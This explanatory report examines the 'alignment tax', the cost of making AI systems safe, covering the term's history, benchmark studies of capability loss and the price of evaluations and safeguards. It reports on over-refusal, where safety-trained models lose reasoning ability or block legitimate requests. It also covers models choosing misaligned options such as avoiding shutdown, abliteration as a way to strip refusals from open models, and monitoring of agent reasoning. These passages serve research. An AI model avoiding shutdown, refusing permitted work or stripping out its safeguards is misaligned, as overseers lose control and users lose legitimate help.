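# The alignment tax: what AI safety work costs and who pays for it

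## What is an alignment tax?

An alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system aligned or safe, compared with the same system without that work. Some writers call it a safety tax. As the field loosely uses the term, an aligned system is one that tries to do what the people responsible for it want. The cost can be money, staff time, delay, extra computing power ("compute"), or worse performance on tasks the model used to do well.

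GPT-6 Astra shows where such costs arise. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, and *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until its output improves by some measure. The first stage, pretraining on a vast body of text, produces a model that knows a great deal but is awkward to use as an assistant.

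Safety training requires additional resources. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike (2022) listed the steps that he and his colleagues at OpenAI followed for early assistants. Staff collect prompts and example answers, and train the model on them. Hired labellers then compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer uses the second model's scores to train the first model further. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People then check the result. Every step requires wages, researcher time and compute, and most need several rounds of debugging.

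An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded from its evaluations that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That put the model at the "Critical" level of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, which required expensive additional safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI also planned for government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model. Such outside evaluators need access, compute and funding. Their work is meant to confirm the developer's claims about critical capabilities and protections, or to add evidence about them, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

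A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a model in use, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. OpenAI set up monitoring of every application in which the Astra model acts on its own over several steps, including in training and evaluation. The monitoring software scans the model's written reasoning and alerts a security team that can interrupt the run. Unlike safety training, which a developer does once per model, a monitor uses compute every time the model runs. Precautions also delayed work. While OpenAI believed only that the model might be at the Critical level, it kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it had moved them to a stricter security standard.

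An audit, which is an independent check of a developer's safety claims or practices against a stated standard, can add the auditor's fee and the time staff spend producing records to the cost. A deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, may also have to retest the model for its own purposes.

### Where the term comes from

The idea of an alignment tax predates the term. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page on the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) compared two imaginary projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system whose abilities are about as broad as a human's or broader. The projects have the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every possible shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence.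 Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore need at least three years if the reckless project needed two, and at least twelve if the reckless project needed ten.

Yudkowsky's case rests largely on analogy. Space probes that nobody can repair after launch need extra testing, and NASA has written almost bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line. He also argued that builders who don't know in advance which part of a system will fail have to over-engineer all of it. His page names delays specific to AI as well, such as waiting for human reviewers, who must approve major actions and can't work faster when the machine does. These arguments make some delay plausible, but they don't establish the 50% figure. Yudkowsky offered it as a sensible working premise, and nobody had run the two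 projects to compare them.

The word "tax" appears nowhere on that page. Secondary accounts disagree about who introduced it, partly because they don't separate the idea from the phrase. The essay *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* credits the idea to Yudkowsky and the spread of the term to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Robin Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, cites a 2021 paper from the developer Anthropic when introducing the concept. The earliest use listed in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from Christiano's talk "Current work in AI alignment", given at a conference in San Francisco in August 2019. He described the tax there as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The talk is often dated 2020, when it appeared in print, but Rohin Shah used the phrase for Christiano's scheme in November 2019, in *Separating beneficial AI into competence,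 alignment, and coping with impacts*.

The first known use of the phrase is Christiano's, in 2019, but the idea goes back at least to Yudkowsky's page of 2017. Christiano attributed the notion to Yudkowsky, and his opening words, "I like this notion", sound as if he was borrowing it. Yudkowsky may well have said "alignment tax" aloud before then, though no text shows whether he did.

Christiano also used the term more narrowly than people do now. He separated alignment from competence and classed most reliability work as competence. As Shah pointed out, the tax in his scheme applied only to alignment. It would not include a filter that stops a criminal from misusing an obedient model. The Anthropic paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) narrowed the term differently, to a loss of performance that leaves aligned models weaker than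 raw ones. The broad sense, also called "safety tax", covers the filter, the lost performance and the cost of testing.

### From no tax to a prohibitive one

The alignment tax reference page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, describes two extremes. With "No Tax", aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all its performance, so the only options are to deploy an unaligned system or get no benefit from AI. According to the page, reality is probably somewhere in between.

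The tax may also be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) disputes the assumption that No Tax is the best case, since alignment work might make a system more capable. Leike had already noted that alignment training sometimes raises scores on standard tests, and he counted such a gain as a negative tax.

For years these extremes had no mathematics behind them. Young supplied some for the capability part of the cost. Assume that a model represents safety and each of its capabilities as directions in the space of its internal activations, so that a shift along a direction changes the matching quality. Let v be the safety direction, a vector of length 1, and let P_C v be the part of v that lies within the space spanned by the capability directions. The tax rate is then

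τ = ‖P_C v‖²

and runs from 0 to 1. If training may shift the activations by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain that leaves every capability untouched is B√(1 − τ). At τ = 0 the whole budget is available for safety. At τ = 0.19 nine tenths of it is, and at τ = 1 none.

Because τ is a squared quantity, it has no sign. It equals 1 when safety and capability point in opposite directions, but also when they point in the same direction, in which case Young's own equations have them rising together. A high τ therefore shows that the two are entangled, but not whether safety reduces capability, even though the scale appears to run from No Tax to Max Tax. The formula also doesn't measure money or time, so a model with τ = 0 could still be very expensive to test.

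Christiano saw two ways to respond to a positive tax, which Shah summarised in the *Alignment Newsletter* of April 2020. One is to pay it, by persuading the people who control AI projects to accept it or by drawing up agreements that help them accept it together. The other is to reduce it through technical research. Researchers can improve the kinds of algorithm they already know how to align until these compete with the rest. Or, as Christiano did, they can look for a way to align a kind that already performs well, ideally one general enough that later improvements to the algorithm carry over to the aligned version.

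The two responses interact, since developers need less persuasion to accept a smaller tax. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned with RLHF to follow instructions. They argued that the field needs low-tax techniques because high-tax ones give developers an incentive to leave highly capable systems unaligned.

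### Performance, development and time

Leike's essay divided alignment taxes into performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes, and most later discussion relies on this division. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) had already made much the same distinction between performance, cost and date in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, but he compared a system with its competitors, while Leike compared an aligned model with its own unaligned version.

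A performance tax is the capability that a model loses because of safety work. If the unaligned model scores Z on a task and the aligned one scores less, the gap is the tax on that task. Refusing legitimate requests also counts, and Leike gave OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as an example. He proposed measuring the loss by the extra compute that the aligned model needs, when it is used, to reach Z. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike put the tax at 40%. Counting only the extra answers, as in the first example, gives 30%, because the model produces three additional answers on one task in ten. The slip is harmless, but it shows how easily these percentages change with the method of counting.

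The development tax is the staff, compute and money that go into safety work. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. He thought most of this cost didn't depend on model size. On its own, that would make the share fall as models grew, but developers of larger models also have reason to hire larger alignment teams.

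The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time that safety work adds before a model's release or use. The RLHF sequence took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By 2022 it took about three, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike warned against assuming that this decline would continue, since more capable models will at some point need different techniques. Astra workloads were paused in 2026 until they could run on secure computers, a kind of time tax that Leike's list of training steps did not include.

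### The baseline problem

Each of these figures is a difference between two systems, and usually only one of them exists. Askell and colleagues could compare both unusually easily because their alignment method was a long prompt of sample conversations placed before the model's task, so they could run the same test with and without it. They found little or no tax on large models, but cautioned that more intensive methods might still impose one. Nobody can remove Astra's security programme in this way to see what the company would have released, and when.

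Even when a baseline exists, it may be the wrong one. InstructGPT's tax was in one respect steeply negative when measured against the raw pretrained model. Leike reported that human judges preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But a company indifferent to safety would sell a model trained to be helpful without refusals, not the raw model. The tax might well be positive when measured against that model, and Leike acknowledged that his comparison did not account for content restrictions.

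The same difficulty affects budgets. RLHF makes a model both safer and easier to sell, and stricter computer security protects a developer's trade secrets as well as the public. An accountant could count all of such an expense as safety, half of it, or only the part the company would not have spent anyway. The last option is closest to the definition but the hardest to establish. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* argues that safety is to some degree a capability, because a system that is not safe at all is not useful at all. It also includes a sceptic's reply that RLHF provides no safety worth mentioning and that, if so, its low cost is no evidence of what alignment costs. The reply is too sweeping for present-day products but fair about future ones.

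An alignment tax given as a percentage should also state what it is a percentage of. Suppose, as Leike does, that AI systems do the alignment research for a new model, and that this work would cost 1% of the model's development budget. If the research systems carried a tax of 1,000%, the cost would rise to 11% of the budget. A reader could see either the 1,000% or the 11% described as "the alignment tax".

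### Paying the bill and bearing the cost

The "tax" in "alignment tax" is a metaphor for a cost that no government collects. The Alignment Forum page warns that the word can mislead, because much of the cost consists of developers' time, compute and lost performance. In Christiano's sense, to "pay the tax" is to accept all of these costs. Even when a law requires a company to run evaluations, the money goes to staff, suppliers and evaluators. A compulsory levy on regulated companies to fund their oversight is close to a tax in the ordinary sense.

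The party that pays a bill may also differ from the party that ends up worse off. Economists call the final distribution of a cost, after prices and wages have adjusted, its incidence. OpenAI pays for Astra's filters at first, but its customers bear part of that expense if it raises prices. Some of the burden is never billed to anyone. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned before the release that the safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate activity. A security engineer whose lawful work sets off the filter can lose an afternoon, which no developer counts in its safety budget. When a government agency tests the model, taxpayers pay unless the state recovers the cost from the developer.

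## How much capability does a model lose when it is made safer?

The performance tax is the part of the alignment tax that researchers can measure most directly, because it takes only a subtraction. They test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, train the model to be safer, and run the benchmark again. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the tax as

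Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D)

where θ_pre and θ_safe are the model's parameters before and after safety training, D is the collection of benchmarks and Φ is the score. A model that scores 70 before and 66 afterwards has a tax of 4 points. If it scores 72 afterwards, the tax is −2.

Not every definition allows that last figure. *SAVeR²* (2026), which deals with reasoning, counts only losses, so a model that holds or raises its score has no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes a result that experiments should test. The signed version is better because it can record a gain. Under any definition, the tax depends heavily on D, since a model can lose twelve points at following instructions and almost nothing in general knowledge.

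Safety training can lower a model's scores on other tasks because it changes the parameters that hold everything else the model has learned. Each small training step moves the parameters to reduce the error on the safety examples. Let g be the gradient of that error, the direction in which it rises fastest, and let h be the gradient of the error on another task, such as translation. A step of size η moves the parameters by −ηg, which changes the translation error by approximately −η⟨h, g⟩. If the inner product ⟨h, g⟩ is positive, translation improves too; if it is zero, translation stays the same; and if it is negative, translation gets worse. Researchers call the accumulated damage catastrophic forgetting. Sun and colleagues treat it as one of several sources of the tax, along with poorly chosen data, badly calibrated refusals and training settings.

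### Early results

Another weakness of training on human preferences is that people reward a model for the tasks they happen to give it. About 46% of the customer prompts behind OpenAI's InstructGPT asked for new text, while only 2.6% asked questions about a supplied passage and 1.9% asked the model to extract information. It is therefore not very surprising that the model got worse at reading comprehension. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on two tests of that skill, SQuAD and DROP, as well as on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation.

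The team greatly reduced the losses through rehearsal, which meant pairing each update that raised the human-preference score with another that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. Raters liked the resulting model as much as the one trained without rehearsal.

Human raters preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3. They chose the full-size InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of benchmark-style tasks, and the raters liked the results much less than InstructGPT. So a model can fall behind on academic tests while becoming more useful to the people who pay for it. These results date from 2022, but the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness also affects later figures in this field.

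A cheaper remedy than rehearsal is to average the model's parameters from before and after training:

θ_avg = (1 − a)θ_before + aθ_after

where a runs from 0 to 1. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Yong Lin and colleagues compared many ways of reducing the tax and found averaging particularly effective. They then let a differ between layers of the network, which improved the trade-off further on two small open models, OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B. (An open model is one whose parameters anyone can download.) Some loss remained even so.

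Averaging the safety-trained model with the old one also loses some of the safety, as one would expect. Sun and colleagues tried it in 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Safety training had cut the model's score for following precise instructions from 64.3 to 51.9. Averaging raised that score to 60.4 but lowered the score for resisting harmful requests from 95.5 to 73.4.

### Reasoning models

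The largest losses on record come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each (s1.1-32B, a DeepSeek model and LIMO) for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They used two such datasets. The responses in SafeChain contain long reasoning, while every response in DirectRefusal has the same short stretch of "thinking" followed by a refusal.

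To measure safety, the researchers asked each model 1,000 other harmful questions and had a moderation model count the harmful answers. The results on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, were as follows.

| Model | Safety training | GPQA accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | none | 58.6 | 60.4 |
| | SafeChain | 51.5 | 30.8 |
| | DirectRefusal | 35.4 | 0.8 |
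| DeepSeek | none | 55.6 | 50.7 |
| | SafeChain | 54.6 | 42.1 |
| | DirectRefusal | 40.4 | 6.3 |
| LIMO | none | 49.5 | 29.5 |
| | SafeChain | 41.4 | 30.5 |
| | DirectRefusal | 34.9 | 1.2 |

For s1.1-32B, the researchers added two mathematics tests. Its average over all three tests fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with SafeChain and to 32.5% with DirectRefusal. The ordinary Qwen model that s1.1-32B is based on averages 40.8%, so the loss from DirectRefusal was larger than the gain from reasoning training.

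The experiment by Huang and colleagues doesn't show that the trade-off between safety and reasoning is unavoidable, although they conclude that it seems to be. It tests only one procedure, in which safety training comes last and contains no ordinary reasoning problems, even though OpenAI had shown three years earlier that rehearsal helps. Training on a thousand copies of the same short thought may also have taught the models to stop thinking as well as to refuse. AIME 2024, one of the mathematics tests, has only thirty problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% with SafeChain amounts to three problems.

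After training on SafeChain, the LIMO model lost eight points of accuracy and gave slightly more harmful answers than before. The DeepSeek model lost only one point with the same data. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain responses, which would make them resemble the model's own reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the DeepSeek model's safety also improved less than that of s1.1-32B.

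The safety training took ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain, on eight H200 chips. The development tax was almost nothing, but the performance tax was very large. Later researchers have mostly tried to take a bit more care at this stage. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training updates the rest. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards responses that software can check.

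### How much newer methods recover

Sun and colleagues turn the inner product ⟨h, g⟩ into a remedy, which they call orthogonal gradient projection. Every few steps, the method computes gradients on a small sample of ordinary tasks, with 100 to 200 examples for each ability it is meant to protect. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span those gradients, it replaces the safety gradient g with

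g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

This removes the part of the safety step that would disturb the protected abilities and keeps the rest. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training first on examples of safe answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Benchmark | Before | After safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (resisting harmful requests) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
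| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

Projection recovered nearly all of the loss in instruction following with almost no loss of safety. It barely helped on GPQA and made the loss on MMLU worse. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, safety training lowered instruction following by 24 points, and projection recovered 14 of them. Projection also reduced safety somewhat on this model, with a WildChat score of 45.8, compared with 59.4 without it.

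The paper's headline figure is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues report that the "average performance gain" on the Qwen model rises from 34.0% to 42.7%. Both figures exactly match the mean percentage change over ten benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores. Four of those benchmarks measure safety. Averaging percentage changes gives far more weight to tests on which the model starts near zero. SimpleQA, where the model answers at most about 3% of questions correctly, accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. The researchers advise reading the average together with the individual scores, which are the better evidence.

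The "before" models were chat models that Alibaba and Meta had already aligned, so the table shows the tax from additional safety training. The method also protects only the abilities that researchers choose to sample. In a related experiment, the SimpleQA score stayed at 1.9 when the team protected only helpfulness, but recovered to 3.2 when they protected only truthfulness.

Projection also makes training take longer. In the simpler version of the experiment, which used only examples of safe answers, plain safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes. It took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 general examples mixed in. Each remedy lowers the performance tax but raises the development tax, which is usually a worthwhile trade for a developer that trains a model once and sells it for months.

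Alignment pretraining starts much earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the training text about AI. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. The researchers gave the models scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained without the synthetic documents chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, while the model trained with them chose it 9% of the time. On questions with no matching synthetic documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

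Those rates come from models that had only been pretrained, whereas the capability scores come from models that had also gone through ordinary assistant training. The safety results comparable to those scores are therefore the ones measured after assistant training, with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. In that test, the models made misaligned choices 34% of the time without the documents and 9% with them. The documents lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by two to four points, from the comparison model's 49%.

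Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. That is fair on average, but some scores fell much more. With the documents spread throughout pretraining, scores fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on physical common sense. When the team added the documents only near the end, the science score fell by two points, but general knowledge dropped from 53% to 47%. They trained each model only once, at about 20,000 chip-hours a run, so they couldn't say how much two identical runs would differ by chance.

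That uncertainty is common in the field. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study that found 29 of 60 popular benchmarks highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close together to distinguish the models well. A thirty-point loss like the one with DirectRefusal is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but a two-point loss or recovery from a single training run may be noise.

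### Different losses in different languages

An average over benchmarks can also hide who loses, particularly when the benchmarks are in English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared English with Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai in four open models: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. The study used harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, because ordinary questions rarely trigger a model's safety training. GPT-5-mini judged whether the safety-trained model or an "unaligned" version of it gave the more helpful answer. The paper defines "safety cost" as how often the unaligned version wins.

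None of the four developers publishes an unaligned version, so the researchers used copies from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse by abliteration. Abliteration compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finds a single direction that separates them, and deletes it from the model's weights. This involves no further training, so it adds no new data that might distort the comparison.

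Non-English users did not bear a higher alignment tax in every model family, despite the word "consistently" in the abstract. Averaged over the five other languages, the tax exceeded the English one by 19.3 points in Gemma-3, 10.9 in Qwen2.5 and 0.6 in Llama-3.3, but was 10.3 points lower in Qwen3. Yoon and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to its weaker safety behaviour outside English, which gives users less protection and so imposes a lower tax. Answer length accounts for some of the gap in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, which shrinks to 13.3 and 8.0 points respectively among answers of similar length.

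Fewer refusals explain only part of the difference. On two of the three question sets, the models refused at similar rates across languages, and the judge marked the safety-trained model down mostly because its answers were less practical or less complete.

A "cost" of 50% would mean a draw between the two models. Gemma-3's cost was about 17% in English and 37% in the other languages, so on average the judge preferred the safety-trained model in every language, but by less outside English. This is probably because abliteration itself does some damage, though taken literally the result is a negative tax in all six languages. On ordinary tasks, the abliterated Gemma-3 scored 2.5 points below the original in English and 3.0 to 4.8 points below it in the other five languages.

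The proxy has a different problem in Llama-3.3, where much of the safety training evidently survived abliteration. The share of dangerous English prompts that got unsafe answers rose only from 8% to 30%, compared with a rise from 5% to 84% in Gemma-3. The near-zero difference between languages may therefore be weak evidence of how much capability that training takes away.

Yoon and colleagues checked the proxy against a model that had never had safety training. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B that differed only in whether 20,000 of their 80,000 examples were about safety. The capability loss was again largest in English, 16.4 points more than the average for four other languages (Korean output was too garbled to use). For the same four languages, the proxy had given a gap of 9.5 points. Both methods found a larger loss in English, but their estimates of the gap differed considerably.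 The check covers only the Qwen3 family, where English speakers are affected most. Nobody has confirmed the proxy in Gemma-3 or Qwen2.5, the models that the claim about non-English users is based on.

A control with ordinary questions gives that claim some support. On those questions, the Gemma-3 gap fell to 6.2 points and the Qwen2.5 gap vanished, which suggests that most of the difference arises where safety training is active. Non-English users of some models probably lose more, but the evidence doesn't extend to models in general.

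### The geometry of the trade-off

Abliteration treats safety as a single direction inside the model, as does the theory of the alignment tax by Young. Besides the tax rate τ, which measures how far the safety direction overlaps with the capability directions, the theory gives the whole menu of trades between safety and capability. Take one safety direction and one capability direction, with an angle α between them, and let B again be the furthest that training may shift the model's internal activity. The largest safety gain ΔS available at a given capability change ΔC is

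ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose that B = 1 and α = 120°, so that safety and capability partly conflict. Then cos α = −0.5 and sin α ≈ 0.87. If the developer insists on losing no capability, ΔC = 0 and the safety gain is 0.87. To get the full gain of 1.00, the developer must accept ΔC = −0.50:

ΔS = (−0.50)(−0.5) + 0.87 × √(1 − 0.25) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.00

Safety can rise by 0.87 with no loss of capability, but gaining the last 0.13 lowers capability by 0.50. Accepting half that loss, 0.25, brings the safety gain to 0.96. If real models behave like this, developers who push a safety score to its maximum give up a lot of capability for very little extra safety. DirectRefusal, with 0.8% harmful answers, may be an example. These figures are distances in the model's internal space, so a loss of 0.50 does not mean losing half the benchmark score.

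The tax rate τ = cos² α is 0.25 at both 120° and 60°, and the free safety gain is 0.87 at both angles. But at 60°, the full safety gain comes with a capability gain of 0.50. Predicting a capability loss therefore requires knowing cos α itself, not just τ.

Young also asks whether the tax is smaller for larger models. The theory splits the tax rate into two parts, τ = τ₀ + R(d), where d is the number of dimensions in the model's internal space. R(d) arises because a model must fit many unrelated features into limited space, so some of them overlap. If m′ unrelated capabilities point in random directions, their expected contribution to the tax rate is m′/d, or about 1% for 40 capabilities in 4,096 dimensions. This part shrinks as models grow, unless the number of capabilities grows just as fast. The other part, τ₀, doesn't shrink with model size. Young's example is persuasive writing, which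 may draw on the same skills as manipulation however large the model is. Researchers could test this by measuring the tax on each task across a family of models of different sizes, to see which taxes keep shrinking and which level off.

No experiments have yet tested the theory directly. Young shows that it fits earlier findings, including Lin's on averaging and Huang's on reasoning, but concedes that any theory with an adjustable angle would fit them too. The theory also assumes that the structure inside a model forms straight directions. If the structure curves instead, the directions may turn as training changes the model, and the formula holds at best for small changes. Sun and colleagues found something similar. When they computed their protected subspace only once, the SimpleQA score ended at 1.5, no better than without protection. When they updated it every five steps, the score was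 3.4.

### From open models to frontier models

Every model in these 2025 and 2026 experiments is open, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. Outsiders can't compare a frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra with and without safety training, because the developer doesn't release the version without it and they can't abliterate a model whose weights they don't have. Some developers train "helpful-only" versions for their own tests, but Yoon and colleagues point out that these are withheld from the public and may not be entirely free of safety training.

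The same mechanism very probably operates in frontier models, because their developers also adjust one set of parameters for many purposes, and gradients can still interfere with one another at larger scale. The size of the loss is harder to predict. Sun and colleagues applied the same safety training to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and instruction-following scores fell by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points respectively. These losses show no trend with model size, so it would be rash to extrapolate from them to far larger models.

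Capability losses in frontier models could be smaller or larger than those in the academic experiments. The experiments mostly train a finished model on a narrow batch of safety data, while a frontier developer can mix safety data with everything else, run many trials and discard the versions that lost too much. The thirty-point loss with DirectRefusal is therefore a poor guide to any product on sale. But the experiments also mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests or picks the better of two options. Frontier developers also need models that stay within their authorised limits through hours of independent work, and none of these studies measures how much capability a model loses from that kind of training.

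The evidence suggests that careful training can keep the average loss on standard benchmarks to a few points in small open models, though losses on particular skills are larger. No public figure of comparable quality exists for frontier models. A developer that already keeps a helpful-only version of its model could provide one by publishing benchmark scores for both versions, without releasing the helpful-only one.

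## What does it cost to test a model and to run its safeguards?

A developer that avoids most of the capability loss from safety training still has to pay for tests before each release and for safeguards that add to the cost of every request.

### Computing power for tests

Public prices are easiest to find for automated tests of agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The bill came to about $40,000, or $1.84 an attempt. The attempts used 2.5 billion tokens, at an average of about $16 per million. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and developers usually charge by the token.)

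The leaderboard has grown since. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the total cost of 242 runs at about $46,000 and the median cost of testing one agent on all the selected benchmarks at roughly $800. At the average of about $190 per run, a full set would cost well over $1,000, so a minority of expensive agents must account for much of the total.

Newer tests cost more per attempt. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks taken from scientific research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* plots the average cost per task for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, on a scale marked from $10 to $50. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the tests before release, gives a score averaged over 700 attempts. At $10 to $50 per attempt, that score would cost an outside customer $7,000 to $35,000.

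Epoch AI, a research organisation, limited spending to $300 on each of the 68 problems in its FrontierMath Erdős test, so one run can cost at most $20,400. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The test measures mathematical ability rather than safety, but it shows that the price of one run is a poor guide to the price of a whole programme.

Testers repeat attempts because a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. The resulting random error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes four times as many. More attempts don't always help, though. On two-thirds of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a given model succeeds either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. As Anthropic notes, most of the uncertainty in the score therefore comes from the choice of tasks. Reducing that uncertainty requires more tasks, which scientists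 have to write and review.

Safety tests can also require running two models at once. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one model tries to get another to misbehave. Each model tested goes through more than 4,100 investigations, most with many separate conversations. The developer uses compute for both sides of each conversation and for the model that grades the result.

### Specialists, volunteers and laboratories

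The price of people's work is much harder to find. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic assessed biological risk with expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and with an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts. It also commissioned two outside organisations to attack its cybersecurity safeguards. The launch announcement describes this work but gives no hours, fees or budget.

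Even an automated benchmark needs experts to check it. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in a physics benchmark because the originals were ambiguous, incomplete or misprinted. Without those corrections, a model could lose marks because of the testers' mistakes.

Comparing models with people adds wages to the cost of testing. METR, a non-profit evaluator, describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. This requires timing people on the tasks. As an illustration, using assumed figures rather than METR's, suppose three people attempt each of 100 tasks, each attempt takes eight hours, and the pay is $100 an hour. Wages would come to $240,000, six times what Kapoor and colleagues spent on compute.

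A study of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work needs still more. Hong and colleagues published such a trial in February 2026, with 153 novices who had worked in a laboratory in 2025. The organisers of a trial like this must recruit volunteers, assign them at random to work with or without an AI model, supervise them at the bench and judge the results. If each of 153 people spent 40 hours on the work at $25 an hour, their pay alone would be $153,000. Laboratory space, materials and supervisors would be extra. (The hours and the wage are again assumptions.)

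Trials of this kind also need many people to detect a modest effect. For two equal groups of n people, with a success rate near p, the smallest difference that a trial will usually detect is roughly

d ≈ 4√(p(1 − p)/n)

where "usually" means four times in five, under the customary 5% limit on false alarms. With 153 people in two groups and a success rate near one half, d is about 23 percentage points. To detect a difference of 10 points, a trial would need about 800 people. And because the models in the trial were those available in mid-2025, developers had already released more capable ones when the results appeared.

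Testing a model's own designs in a laboratory doesn't require volunteers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, tools to design proteins that bind to 12 biological targets, then had two outside organisations test the designs. This measured scientific ability, but a developer worried about biological weapons may need similar evidence. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say what the testing cost either.

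Outside evaluators may also run short of time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The short schedule kept the time-to-deployment tax low, but it led SecureBio to reduce the scope of its assessment.

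An evaluator's own accounts can also understate the cost. METR disclosed that it doesn't pay for all the compute it uses when it works with companies' models, so the developers cover part of the expense.

### Longer tasks

An agent's bill can grow faster than the length of its task because the model usually reads its earlier work again at every step. If each step adds k tokens to the record and the task takes n steps, the total reading is

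k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2

At 2,000 tokens a step, a 100-step task requires reading about 10 million tokens. Doubling the task to 200 steps quadruples the reading to about 40 million.

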